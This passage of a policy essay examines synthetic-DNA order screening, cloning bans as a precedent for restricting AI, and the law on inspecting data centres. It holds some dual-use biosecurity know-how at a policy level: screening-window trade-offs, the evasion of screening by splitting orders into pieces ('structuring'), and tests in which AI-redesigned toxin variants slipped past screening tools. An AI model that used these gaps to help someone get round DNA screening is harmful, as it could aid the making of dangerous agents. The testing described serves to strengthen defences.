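The company first establishes who is ordering. Most large suppliers follow the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group founded in 2009. They ask for the customer's institution, address and telephone number, and check names against government lists of barred people. Under US guidance, they should also look for warning signs, such as a planned use that doesn't fit the customer's job or an unusual method of payment. The process resembles the know-your-customer checks that banks run, with added questions about the customer's scientific work. Amateurs and people who have just started a company find it harder to pass, and may have to supply references.

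Software then compares the sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. In the United States, the core of the list is the "select agents", which the government considers a severe threat to health or farming and already controls by law. Cells read a gene in groups of three letters, and each group stands for one building block of a protein. Reading can begin at any of three positions on either of DNA's two strands, so the software checks six possible translations as well as the DNA itself.

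Many matches are innocent, because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless relatives. Under the US guidance of 2010, a company needed to follow up only if a stretch of the order resembled a listed organism more closely than any unlisted one. An expert reviews the remaining matches and may ask the customer about the project. The company then ships the order or refuses it. If the company can't resolve its doubts, it contacts the nearest FBI office, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. IGSC members keep the screening records for at least eight years.

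In 2010, some people asked the government to give refused customers a right of appeal. It declined, saying that companies may turn down orders for many reasons anyway. A refused researcher therefore can't appeal, as a gun buyer who fails a background check can, but she does get a chance to explain herself before being refused, which a bank customer does not.

### How short a piece to check

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company, ordered a piece of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. The piece was harmless. It contained only 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 letters, and suppliers then generally didn't screen orders that short.

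The minimum length that software must be able to recognise is called the screening window. It was 200 letters in the 2010 guidance and fell to 50 in the 2023 version. A shorter window catches smaller pieces, but it also raises more false alarms. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the list of dangerous sequences contains N letters in total and somebody orders a random sequence of L letters. With a window of w letters, the expected number of exact matches by pure chance is about

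(L − w + 1) × N ÷ 4^w

For an order of 1,000 letters and a list of one billion, this gives:

- w = 20: 981 × 10⁹ ÷ (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.9 matches per order
- w = 30: 971 × 10⁹ ÷ (1.15 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 0.0000008
- w = 50: 951 × 10⁹ ÷ (1.27 × 10³⁰) ≈ 0.00000000000000000075

If a 20-letter match were enough to raise an alarm, the software would flag more than half of all harmless genes of this size. At 50 letters, chance matches are very rare. Some false alarms remain because a dangerous bacterium and a harmless relative may have inherited the same 50 letters and differ only further along the gene. Others occur because the software has to accept near matches in order to recognise a slightly altered toxin.

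An expert has to spend time clearing each false alarm. If a gene sells for 80 dollars and clearing an alarm costs another 80, software that flags 1 percent of orders adds 80 cents to the average order. At 10 percent, it adds 8 dollars, a tenth of the price. Epstein and colleagues report that companies told the government in 2020 that the burden was growing, because the price of DNA kept falling while the cost of experts did not.

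Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objects that even the 50-letter window in the current American rule invites structuring, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have built a tool that screens an order as a whole instead of checking each piece separately. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports that the tool caught every disguised order in their test data without a false alarm. Real orders are messier than test data, and a supplier sees only its own. In 2004, the geneticist George Church proposed that a central clearing house look for related orders across companies. This would make structuring much harder, but it would also create a single database showing which laboratory is working on what.

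### Testing the companies and the software

With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Esvelt tested 38 suppliers by ordering disguised fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. They placed the orders on behalf of an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. In 2024 they announced that 36 of the 38 suppliers had shipped fragments.

A customer without a laboratory has no obvious use for influenza genes, yet few of the suppliers seem to have been troubled by this. The American regulators who licensed fake companies to buy radioactive material made a similar mistake. In the suppliers' defence, the fragments were legal to sell and the customer was a real organisation with honest intentions. The exercise doesn't show how they would have treated a stranger.

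In an October 2025 study in *Science*, a team led by Microsoft used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 toxins and other harmful proteins, and ran the sequences through four screening tools. The tools differed widely in how many they caught, and the weakest flagged only 23 percent. After the developers patched their software, it caught 72 percent of the variants on average, and 97 percent of those that the researchers thought most likely to work.

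The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the screening companies released their fixes before the paper appeared, and argues that somebody has to pay for such updates indefinitely. The low average matters less than it seems, because it includes many designs that would probably do nothing. The remaining 3 percent is more worrying, although an attacker would have to test those designs in a laboratory to find out which worked.

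Both tests point to a weakness in comparing orders with a list of known threats. In August 2026 *Science* published the genomes of 16 working viruses that AI had designed. The viruses infect only bacteria, but they suggest that a dangerous sequence may one day not resemble anything on a list. Software would then have to predict what a sequence does. In 2010 the US National Academies considered this impossible. If prediction remains unreliable, screening will have to rely more on checking the customer.

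### Keeping orders and hazards secret

Biotechnology companies don't want a screening service, a rival or a government to read the sequences they order, because a new drug may be worth billions. Blackwatch, one of the first screening programs, dealt with this after 2001 by running inside the DNA company, so that no order had to leave it.

The list of hazards needs protection too. Suppliers have long asked the government for one good database, which would save them money and make their decisions more consistent. But a public, annotated list of the sequences that make pathogens deadly would also help someone trying to build a pathogen, a danger commenters raised when the government revised its guidance in 2022.

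SecureDNA, a free system that grew out of a project launched at MIT in 2019, keeps both sides secret. It compares orders and hazards only in encrypted form. In outline, the calculation works like this:

1. The supplier's computer cuts the order into short overlapping fragments and turns each fragment x into a number, H(x). It then raises that number to a random secret power r, which gives H(x)^r.
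2. Several servers, each holding part of a secret key k, together raise the result to the power k. They receive a different meaningless number each time and can't work out the fragment.
3. The supplier removes its own secret r, which leaves H(x)^k.
4. The database contains the hazards in the same form, H(h)^k. If two numbers are equal, the fragment is on the list.

These calculations use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly recover the key from the results. A thief who stole the database would have a list of numbers and would need the cooperation of several servers to read it. He could still submit guesses one at a time, so the operators have to control who can submit queries and how often.

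Encryption hides an order only from outsiders, because the manufacturer must know the sequence to make it. When an order matches a hazard, a person also has to see what matched. And the system can only test whether encrypted numbers are equal, so its operators must work out likely variants of each hazard and add them beforehand. Even so, the operators can search everyone's orders while reading almost none of them, which few monitoring regimes achieve.

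### Who pays when screening is voluntary

For two decades, companies screened orders mostly by choice. They feared the scandal that would follow an attack, and some also wanted to shape the rules before Congress did, having seen the law it passed in 2004. That law made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison, but defined the virus so loosely that it arguably also covered the virus used in the smallpox vaccine.

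Competition strained the arrangement early. In 2009, while a group of German firms was finishing a code that required human experts to judge matches, two of the largest manufacturers announced a cheaper method that would automatically compare orders with a prepared list, without expert review. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that many firms already screened orders better than this, and the two manufacturers dropped the plan within months. That November they and three others founded the IGSC, whose protocol kept the human review.

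Public criticism worked because the firms were few and well known. By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently, according to Mehta and Hopkins. A company that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that some supplier will eventually choose profit over screening, and that one careless supplier undermines all the others. He wants Congress to require screening.

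His company would benefit from such a law, since it already pays for screening and its cheaper rivals would have to start. He may still be right, because attackers can buy from the least careful company that will sell to them, and a voluntary system can't make that company screen. Mehta and Hopkins warn, however, that large firms can more easily afford to comply and might use regulation to keep out small ones. Free tools such as SecureDNA reduce this danger because a new company doesn't have to build its own.

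### The law at the end of 2026

The United States first attached a condition to research funding. Under a framework that the White House issued in 2024, scientists with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they screened orders. The rule was due to start on 26 April 2025, but President Trump had by then revoked the order it rested on. On 5 May 2025 he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed that deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, it was unclear which rules applied. Ram (2026) pointed out on 2 October, in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, that a stricter stage of the old framework would begin in eleven days and that the government still hadn't published the guidance for it.

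The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, describes the main changes. Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, which have to verify their customers and check every order of 50 letters or more. Suppliers can no longer just declare that they comply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of hazards, approve the screening software and test it by trying to get dangerous orders past it. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose her funding at once and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against her whole university.

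The software must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A DNA order reveals much less about a person's private life than a bank statement. But if the software sends reports before an expert reviews the match, most will concern honest scientists, and the FBI will struggle to find the important ones, as financial investigators do.

About three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money, according to estimates in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The policy binds the customers who are least likely to be dangerous, since a terrorist doesn't need a federal grant to buy DNA. Its main benefit will be indirect, if suppliers that must screen orders from universities find it easier to screen every order. The policy doesn't require them to do so, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start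 screening. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by 王, welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get the money for its share of the work.

| Measure | Who would have to screen | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Researchers can lose funding | Full effect in October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All suppliers selling to US customers | Commerce Department to enforce | Introduced January 2026 |
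| EU Biotech Act | All companies making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of yearly worldwide revenue | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, it is voluntary | None | Published |

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsor the Senate bill (summarised in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Each bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to merge the two into one law.

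The British guidance asks companies to verify every customer and to have customers update their details every 18 months, but companies are not legally required to follow it. As written, the EU proposal is the strongest of the four, because it covers private buyers and has member states audit suppliers. Neither China nor India has a national policy, although large Chinese manufacturers such as BGI belong to the IGSC. The United States buys roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole American market could influence about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell there. Some suppliers don't need American customers, however, so the law might not influence them.

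### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

Screening orders depends on customers buying their DNA from a supplier. Benchtop synthesisers, which are about the size of a large printer, let laboratories make their own. This saves scientists days of waiting and keeps their designs private, but it also leaves no order for a supplier to screen.

The main point of control then moves from the firms that make DNA to the firms that make DNA synthesis machines. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of these machines. The new policy makes monitoring continuous by requiring each machine to block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised. Machines can be used offline only within limits that NIST verifies. Encrypted screening is especially useful here because it lets a machine get authorisation without revealing the DNA design.

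A lock on a DNA synthesizer is a weaker safeguard than a supplier who can refuse an order. The machine's owner has it unsupervised for years, and may try to defeat the lock or sell the machine to someone the manufacturer never checked. Companies and scientists who commented on the 2022 draft guidance pointed out that manufacturers would have to track each machine for its whole life, and that nobody had told them how. Bostrom would prefer that only a few closely watched firms have the machines, which would avoid the problem but take a useful tool away from thousands of honest laboratories.

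The new rule also doesn't apply to machines already in use, a gap that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects to, 王 reports. The policy only encourages manufacturers to buy old machines back or accept them as trade-ins. But old machines still need fresh chemicals. Church suggested in 2004 that the state should license the chemicals as well as the instruments, which would give it some control over machines it failed to register in time.

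## Prohibiting human cloning

States that monitor DNA orders allow the trade but try to keep dangerous customers out. Many of these states have instead prohibited human cloning. The bans involve very little surveillance, yet nobody has proved that a cloned person exists. Campaigners for a ban on advanced AI cite this record as evidence that societies can forgo a technology.

### One lamb from 277 eggs

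A clone is a genetic copy of another individual. To make one by nuclear transfer, scientists remove the nucleus, which holds nearly all the DNA, from an egg. They then fuse the egg with a body cell from the animal they want to copy. An electric pulse makes it start dividing like a fertilised egg, and scientists transfer the embryo to a womb.

In 1996 a team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland used nuclear transfer to produce Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The team fused 277 eggs with udder cells. Only 29 developed into embryos that could be implanted. The team implanted them in 13 ewes, and one ewe gave birth to a lamb.

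Monkeys proved harder to clone. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon transferred 67 cloned embryos to ten females and got five pregnancies but no births, according to The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*. The first two cloned monkeys followed in 2018. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, reports that the Chinese team behind them needed about 80 embryos and six pregnancies. At that rate, each cloned human baby would take about 40 embryos and three pregnancies, two of which would fail. The New Atlantis (2015) argues that the first cloned children would be subjects of a dangerous experiment to which they could not consent. Even people who disagree with the journal on other questions in this field mostly accept that argument.

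Scientists can also stop after five or six days and take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. Mitalipov's team first did this with human embryos in 2013. Because the cells carry the patient's DNA, tissue grown from them should not provoke an immune reaction. People usually call the two uses reproductive and therapeutic cloning. The New Atlantis rejects the distinction because both create a human embryo and differ only in whether someone places it in a womb.

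### Britain bans one use and licenses the other

British law concentrates on implantation. A clinic may place an embryo in a woman only if the embryo came from an egg and a sperm and nobody has altered its DNA, with one exception for an inherited disease. Anyone who implants a cloned or edited embryo faces up to ten years in prison.

A scientist who wants to clone embryos for research needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which also licenses and inspects fertility clinics. She must show that the project needs human embryos, and she may not keep them beyond 14 days. The authority granted the first such licence to a team in Newcastle in 2004.

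The original act of 1990 described an embryo as the result of fertilisation, which nuclear transfer does not involve. An anti-abortion group pointed this out, and in November 2001 the High Court agreed that the act did not cover clones. Parliament passed an emergency ban within three weeks. Higher courts later reversed the ruling, but the case shows how easily a new technique can fall outside an old definition. Canada's law of 2004 bans creating a human clone "by using any technique", whereas American bills usually describe nuclear transfer. Embryo models now raise the same problem. McKay (2026), in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming*, reports that scientists grow lifelike models from stem cells and that no American law decides when such a model counts as an embryo.

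The exception is for mitochondrial disease, which mothers pass on through a small amount of DNA outside the nucleus. Since 2015 the regulator has been able to let clinics, case by case, move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg. The technique resembles cloning, but the child inherits nuclear DNA from both parents and so is not a copy of anyone. By July 2025 the Newcastle team had reported eight births. Parliament could allow the technique while keeping the ban because an inspectorate already supervised the clinics.

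### Why Congress passed nothing

The United States has never made human cloning a federal crime, although hardly anyone in Congress defends cloning to make a child. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* attributes this failure to a disagreement over cloning embryos for research. Most Republicans wanted to ban both kinds of cloning because they regarded destroying an embryo as killing a human being. Most Democrats wanted to ban only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb, so that medical research could continue. Opponents called the Democratic bills "clone-and-kill" laws because scientists could legally only freeze or destroy a cloned embryo.

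The House of Representatives passed the broad ban in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on either bill. The House rejected the narrow ban in 2007 by 213 votes to 204. A Republican proposal from 2001 would have outlawed cloning with intent to implant the embryo and left open what happened to embryos in laboratories, but it did not become law either. Each camp preferred no law to one that accepted the other side's position on research.

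Three weaker controls fill part of the gap. Congress forbids federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. By 2015, seventeen states had banned cloning, and seven of those also banned cloning for research, but more than half of the states had no cloning law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves experimental treatments, wrote to research ethics boards in 1998 that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse for safety reasons. No court has tested this claim of authority.

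| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning to make a child | Crime, up to 10 years in prison | No federal crime; FDA would refuse permission; some states ban it |
| Cloning for research | Legal with a licence | Legal unless a state bans it, but without federal money for creating embryos |
| Pregnancy from an edited embryo | Crime, up to 10 years in prison | FDA may not consider an application |
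| Inspection of embryo research | National regulator | No dedicated federal inspectorate |

Expert advice did not resolve the dispute. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass 1998) reports that a national bioethics commission called in June 1997 for a federal law against attempts to clone a child. In July 2026 Senators Ted Cruz and Raphael Warnock proposed a new commission to advise Congress on AI and biotechnology. The Center for Bioethics and Culture (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed the proposal. Such a commission can clarify what legislators disagree about, but this was already clear in 1997.

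Governments divided in the same way. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, but lets each state define "human being", so countries could join whether or not they allowed research on embryos. At the United Nations, France and Germany proposed a treaty in 2001 against cloning children. The United States and its allies insisted that it also cover cloning for research. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity". It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and Britain, India and South Korea voted against it. Because some governments held out for a wider ban, there is no binding global treaty against cloning children, which almost every government condemns.

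### Who does the watching

No officials search for clones. The bans rely on the difficulty of hiding a project that needs many people. At the success rate of the experiment that produced Dolly the sheep, and with about a dozen eggs from each donor, a cloner would need some 23 egg donors. American clinics were paying roughly 5,000 dollars per donor in 2015, so the eggs would cost about 115,000 dollars, which a rich person could afford. But the donors, laboratory staff and surrogate mothers would each know part of what was happening. The pregnancies would be visible for months, and a simple DNA comparison could later confirm that a child was a clone.

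The burden on everyone else is slight. Britain's regulator keeps a register of sensitive information about fertility treatments, but it would need one even without a ban on cloning, partly so that people conceived with donated eggs or sperm can learn about their origins.

Four cases show how well this informal watching works.

The Raëlians, a religious group that believed aliens had told it to clone humans, founded a company called Clonaid in 1997. The FDA stopped Clonaid's work at a laboratory in West Virginia, so the agency's claim of authority was effective at least once. Clonaid moved to the Bahamas and announced in December 2002 that a cloned girl named Eve had been born. By 2004 it claimed 14 clones. It never allowed independent tests, supposedly to protect the families, and Greely writes that few people believe it. The demand for proof helped discredit Clonaid's public claims, but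 it would not reveal a real clone whose parents kept quiet.

In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported in *Science* that he had cloned human embryos and derived stem cells from them, including 11 lines from 185 eggs. The reviewers did not notice that he had invented the results. A former member of his team alerted a television programme, and young scientists on an internet forum found duplicated photographs. By the end of 2005 his claims had been discredited. His laboratory also turned out to have used more than 2,000 eggs, some from his own junior researchers.

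He Jiankui went further than Hwang, because his experiment was real. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A third child from the experiment was born in 2019. Chinese guidelines forbade such pregnancies, but he got past the hospital with a forged ethics approval. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some objected privately, but none alerted the authorities. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China had no specific penalty for implanting edited embryos until 2021, when it criminalised implanting either edited or cloned ones.

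The fourth case concerns ordinary gene therapy, whose effects patients do not pass on to their children. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl died in Shanghai a week after doctors injected an experimental gene editor into the fluid around her brain and spinal cord. The hospital's ethics review concluded that the treatment had caused her death. In December the researchers published their animal experiments in *Nature* without mentioning her. The public learned of the death only in July 2026, when *Science* and Retraction Watch reported it, according to Excélsior's *Dos niños mueren en ensayos clínicos en China*. Joy Zhang of the University of Kent, quoted in Antena 3's *Au plătit 860.000 de dolari pe un experiment*, finds the case more worrying than He Jiankui's experiment because the researchers were established scientists at a prestigious university.

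Journals are a poor means of detecting violations because they receive only what authors choose to submit. Colleagues know more but often stay silent. Bank employees who suspect a customer have a legal duty to report him and a place to send the report, but the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's work had no such duty and nowhere to report it. A duty to report only attempted pregnancies, with protection for those who speak up, would strengthen the bans without exposing many people to scrutiny.

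### Companies that want to edit embryos

About 70 countries ban pregnancies from edited embryos, according to Kauno diena's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*. The American ban is unusual in that a clinic needs the FDA's permission for such an experiment, but Congress has forbidden the agency to consider applications.

Several American companies nevertheless want to make embryo editing a treatment. Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026) reports that Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about 30 million dollars from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders quarreled, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started a successor called Origin Genomics. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* also mentions a third company, Bootstrap Bio.

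NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin's laboratory in New York, where scientists take stem cells from donated embryos and test whether editing tools can correct inherited mutations. Tie hopes to collect enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Nicole and Asaf Ezra donated embryos and have also invested in the company. Nicole inherited a mutation that causes bowel growths that can become cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. On average, half of such a couple's embryos don't inherit the mutation, so clinics can usually select a healthy one without editing. The Ezras obtained only one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage.

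The ban therefore hurts a few families, but the technique is not ready. Ordinary CRISPR can make an embryo lose a whole chromosome, and newer tools that change single DNA letters are more accurate but not yet proven safe. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR that Origin was giving people false hope and that a mistake could set back the field. Fyodor Urnov of the University of California, Berkeley, suspects that the companies really want to improve babies rather than prevent disease, which Tie denies for her own firm.

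Japan already prohibited pregnancies from gene-edited embryos, but without penalties. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reported that parliament passed a bill against "designer babies" in July 2026. UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному* reports that from July 2027, anyone who transfers an edited embryo to a womb will face criminal punishment, while laboratory research may continue under a minister's supervision. Tsutomu Sawai of Hiroshima University, whom UA.News quotes, welcomes the law but warns that people may travel to countries with weaker rules.

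### Did the bans work?

The absence of human clones is weak evidence that the bans work. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, President Clinton declared a moratorium on human cloning. MIT Technology Review's *Good-bye Dolly,…* remarked, "This stops nothing", because as far as anyone knew nobody was trying. Many countries have never banned cloning, and no proven clone has appeared there either. Greely calls this a real mystery. Grieving parents, ambitious scientists and self-absorbed billionaires might still have reasons to try, but nobody has announced a serious attempt since the early 2000s.

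Part of the answer is that cloning lost its medical purpose. In 2006 and 2007 researchers learned to turn ordinary skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. As a result, the bans on cloning research also held back medical research less than they might have. In *An Outright, Upfront Condemnation Of Cloning Research Is Premature*, the biologist Michel Revel objected to condemning the research so early. His objection was reasonable when nobody knew that an alternative would be found.

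Embryo editing offers a rough comparison with cloning. Both are unsafe and widely prohibited ways to produce a child, and a fertility clinic could help carry out either. But many more parents want what editing offers, a child without a family disease. Edited children were born six years after researchers first described CRISPR as an editing tool in 2012. Human cloning has been at least conceivable since 1997, yet there are only unproven claims that anyone has done it. This difference suggests that much of the restraint people credit to cloning bans came from low demand.

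But the comparison also supports the law. The companies have money, customers and technical skill, yet at least Origin is trying to change the American rule rather than defy it. Bans seem to restrain businesses better than people acting alone, because a firm that hopes to sell a treatment to thousands of families needs investors, insurance and clinics, so it can't easily operate illegally.

### From cloning to AI

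The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), makes a careful historical case that societies can forgo technologies, though he does not discuss cloning. His examples include a 10-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller planned and nobody built, radiological weapons that three powers abandoned, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Maas argues that people underestimate how often this happens because they remember failed arms control and hear little about weapons that were never built. They may also conclude afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Some projects ended because of concern about risk, but others ended because of cost or bureaucratic rivalry, which lawmakers cannot count on to stop a technology.

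In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue more simply that governments could restrict AI research because they already restrict drugs, housing, nuclear power and even hairdressing. These examples don't fully support their case, because prohibiting a line of research everywhere and indefinitely is a much stronger measure. Licensing hairdressers slows entry into a trade that otherwise continues as before, and drug regulation delays products that eventually reach patients. The ban on human cloning is a closer precedent, although Yudkowsky and Soares don't use it here.

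Sceptics answer that cloning was an easy case because it disgusted people, attracted little money and gave no country an advantage over its rivals. Kass treated repugnance as a form of moral wisdom, but in a survey described on a BMJ blog, only about a third of participants chose disgust from a list of reactions to human cloning. Public disapproval may have rested as much on the danger to the child. The arguments about money and strategy are much stronger, since AI companies already earn large revenues from each improvement and governments want AI for their armed forces. Maas himself concedes most of this, observing that past restraint was easier where a technology took a long time to build, offered no profitable uses along the way, belonged to a single institution or aroused public aversion, and that these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

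Governments can ban a technology before it exists. Some countries banned human cloning before Dolly was born, and many others did so years before anyone could clone a human embryo. These bans are counterexamples to another objection, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist," the subtitle of Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which replies to Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). But for cloning, lawmakers could name one physical act, the transfer of an embryo to a womb, that separates permitted research from the forbidden result. Nobody has identified an equally clear step between an ordinary AI model and a superintelligent one. Lawmakers would need a substitute, such as a limit on computing power, and would have to revise it as methods improved. They would also have to decide how much of the research leading up to that point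 to forbid, a kind of question that Congress and the United Nations failed to settle for cloning.

The history of human cloning shows that a technology can go unbuilt for decades even when it is possible to build. It also shows that a ban can hold with very little intrusion when few people want to break it. It gives no reason to expect that a ban on AI would hold with so little intrusion, because the incentive to break it would be far greater.

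The consequences of a breach also differ. When He Jiankui broke the rules, three children were born with edited genes, a court punished him, and governments strengthened their laws. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, nobody would be left to punish a violation or strengthen the law. An AI ban would therefore have to detect preparations by checking chips and data centres, instead of waiting for a colleague to talk or for the equivalent of a birth announcement.

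## Inspecting private premises

Officials may have to enter a data centre to find out what is running in it, and the building usually belongs to a company. Disputes over government searches of private property are older than the United States. British customs officers used open-ended warrants to search colonial merchants' premises for smuggled goods, and resentment of these searches helped produce the Fourth Amendment. American and European courts have since worked out when officials may enter a business, and an international treaty lets foreign inspectors into private chemical plants.

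### When American inspectors need a warrant

Norman See refused to let a fire inspector into his locked Seattle warehouse without a warrant, and a court fined him $100. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and held that business owners, like people in their homes, have a right to be free from unreasonable entry by officials.

*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) applied this rule to federal safety inspectors. An inspector had asked to see the working areas of a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. Bill Barlow, who ran the firm, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had; the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused to let the inspector in, and the Court ruled in Barlow's favor, five to three.

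The government had argued that owners would hide hazards while an inspector was getting a warrant. The majority answered that he could get one *ex parte*, without notifying or hearing from the owner, and then return unannounced. He would have to show only that the agency had followed reasonable standards in choosing whom to inspect, and would not need evidence that the firm had broken a rule.

Some businesses get less protection. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court let officials inspect a licensed gun dealer's storeroom without a warrant, reasoning that anyone who takes a federal licence to sell guns knows that inspectors will come. *New York v. Burger* (1987) extended this exception for "closely regulated" industries to junkyards. Five plainclothes police officers had walked into Joseph Burger's yard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of the cars he had bought.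 He had neither. They copied down serial numbers, found stolen vehicles and arrested him. The Court upheld the search by six to three and set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work. Stolen cars pass through a junkyard quickly, so the police needed surprise.
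3. The statute must do the job of a warrant. It must make clear to owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that New York required little of junkyards beyond a fee, a registration and a record book. He wrote that if this counted as close regulation, few businesses in the city would escape it. Five years later, New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution.

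The Supreme Court itself became stricter in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for six months. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. It had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years (liquor, guns, mines and junkyards), and it declined to add hotels because they are not intrinsically dangerous. Hotel owners must therefore be able to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they face a penalty. The police can still demand the register with a simple form, and can guard it until the review if they fear that the owner will alter it. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought these protections excessive for the inspection of a guest book, given how often traffickers use cheap motels.

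*Patel* protects hotel owners rather than their guests. Under the third-party doctrine, a guest generally can't object if the hotel chooses to hand over her details.

### An imagined data-centre inspection

Suppose Congress made companies declare their largest AI data centres, and let federal inspectors enter without a warrant to count the chips and read the logs of what had run on them. A court would first ask whether the industry is closely regulated. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court held that this ultimately depends on how pervasive and regular the regulation is, so even a new industry could qualify. If only industries with a long history of regulation qualified, the Court pointed out, officials could never have inspected nuclear power plants without a warrant.

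But Congress probably couldn't create the exception just by passing an inspection law. In *Patel*, the Court gave no weight to licences, taxes and similar rules that most businesses face. Congress would need a substantial body of rules for these data centres, covering security, staff and records. The government would also have to persuade judges that the centres are dangerous in a way that ordinary server farms are not.

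A court would then apply *Burger*'s three conditions. The first is a substantial government interest, and preventing mass deaths is plainly one. The second is that warrantless inspections must be necessary, which depends on what the inspectors want to see. A company could delete logs in minutes but would need days to remove ten thousand chips, so the case for surprise is strong for checking logs and weak for counting chips. Even for logs, a judge might say that inspectors can get a warrant *ex parte*, without notifying the company. The third is that the statute must adequately replace the warrant, so it would have to specify who may enter, how often and which records they may read. It should also name what inspectors must leave alone, such as customers' files and the models' trained parameters.

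A careful Congress would provide for warrants anyway. Under *Barlow's*, choosing a site at random from the list of declared sites would be enough to justify one. An official could complete the paperwork in a few hours, and having a warrant would remove the company's best argument in court.

### Business premises in European law

The European Convention on Human Rights protects a person's "home". In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights extended this protection to a lawyer's office, but added that states may have more freedom to intrude on business premises. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), it extended the protection to companies. French officials investigating rigged bids for road contracts had raided 56 firms and taken thousands of documents without a judge's permission.

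The court has no special category for closely regulated industries. For any search, it asks whether the law limits officials clearly enough and whether the intrusion is proportionate. A judge doesn't always have to approve the search beforehand. In *Delta Pekárny* (2014), a case about a Czech bakery company, the court would have accepted a thorough judicial review afterwards, but the company had not had one. Italian law on tax inspections had much the same fault as the Los Angeles hotel rule. In *Italgomme Pneumatici* (2025), the court found that it gave inspectors almost unlimited discretion over which businesses they entered and what they looked for.

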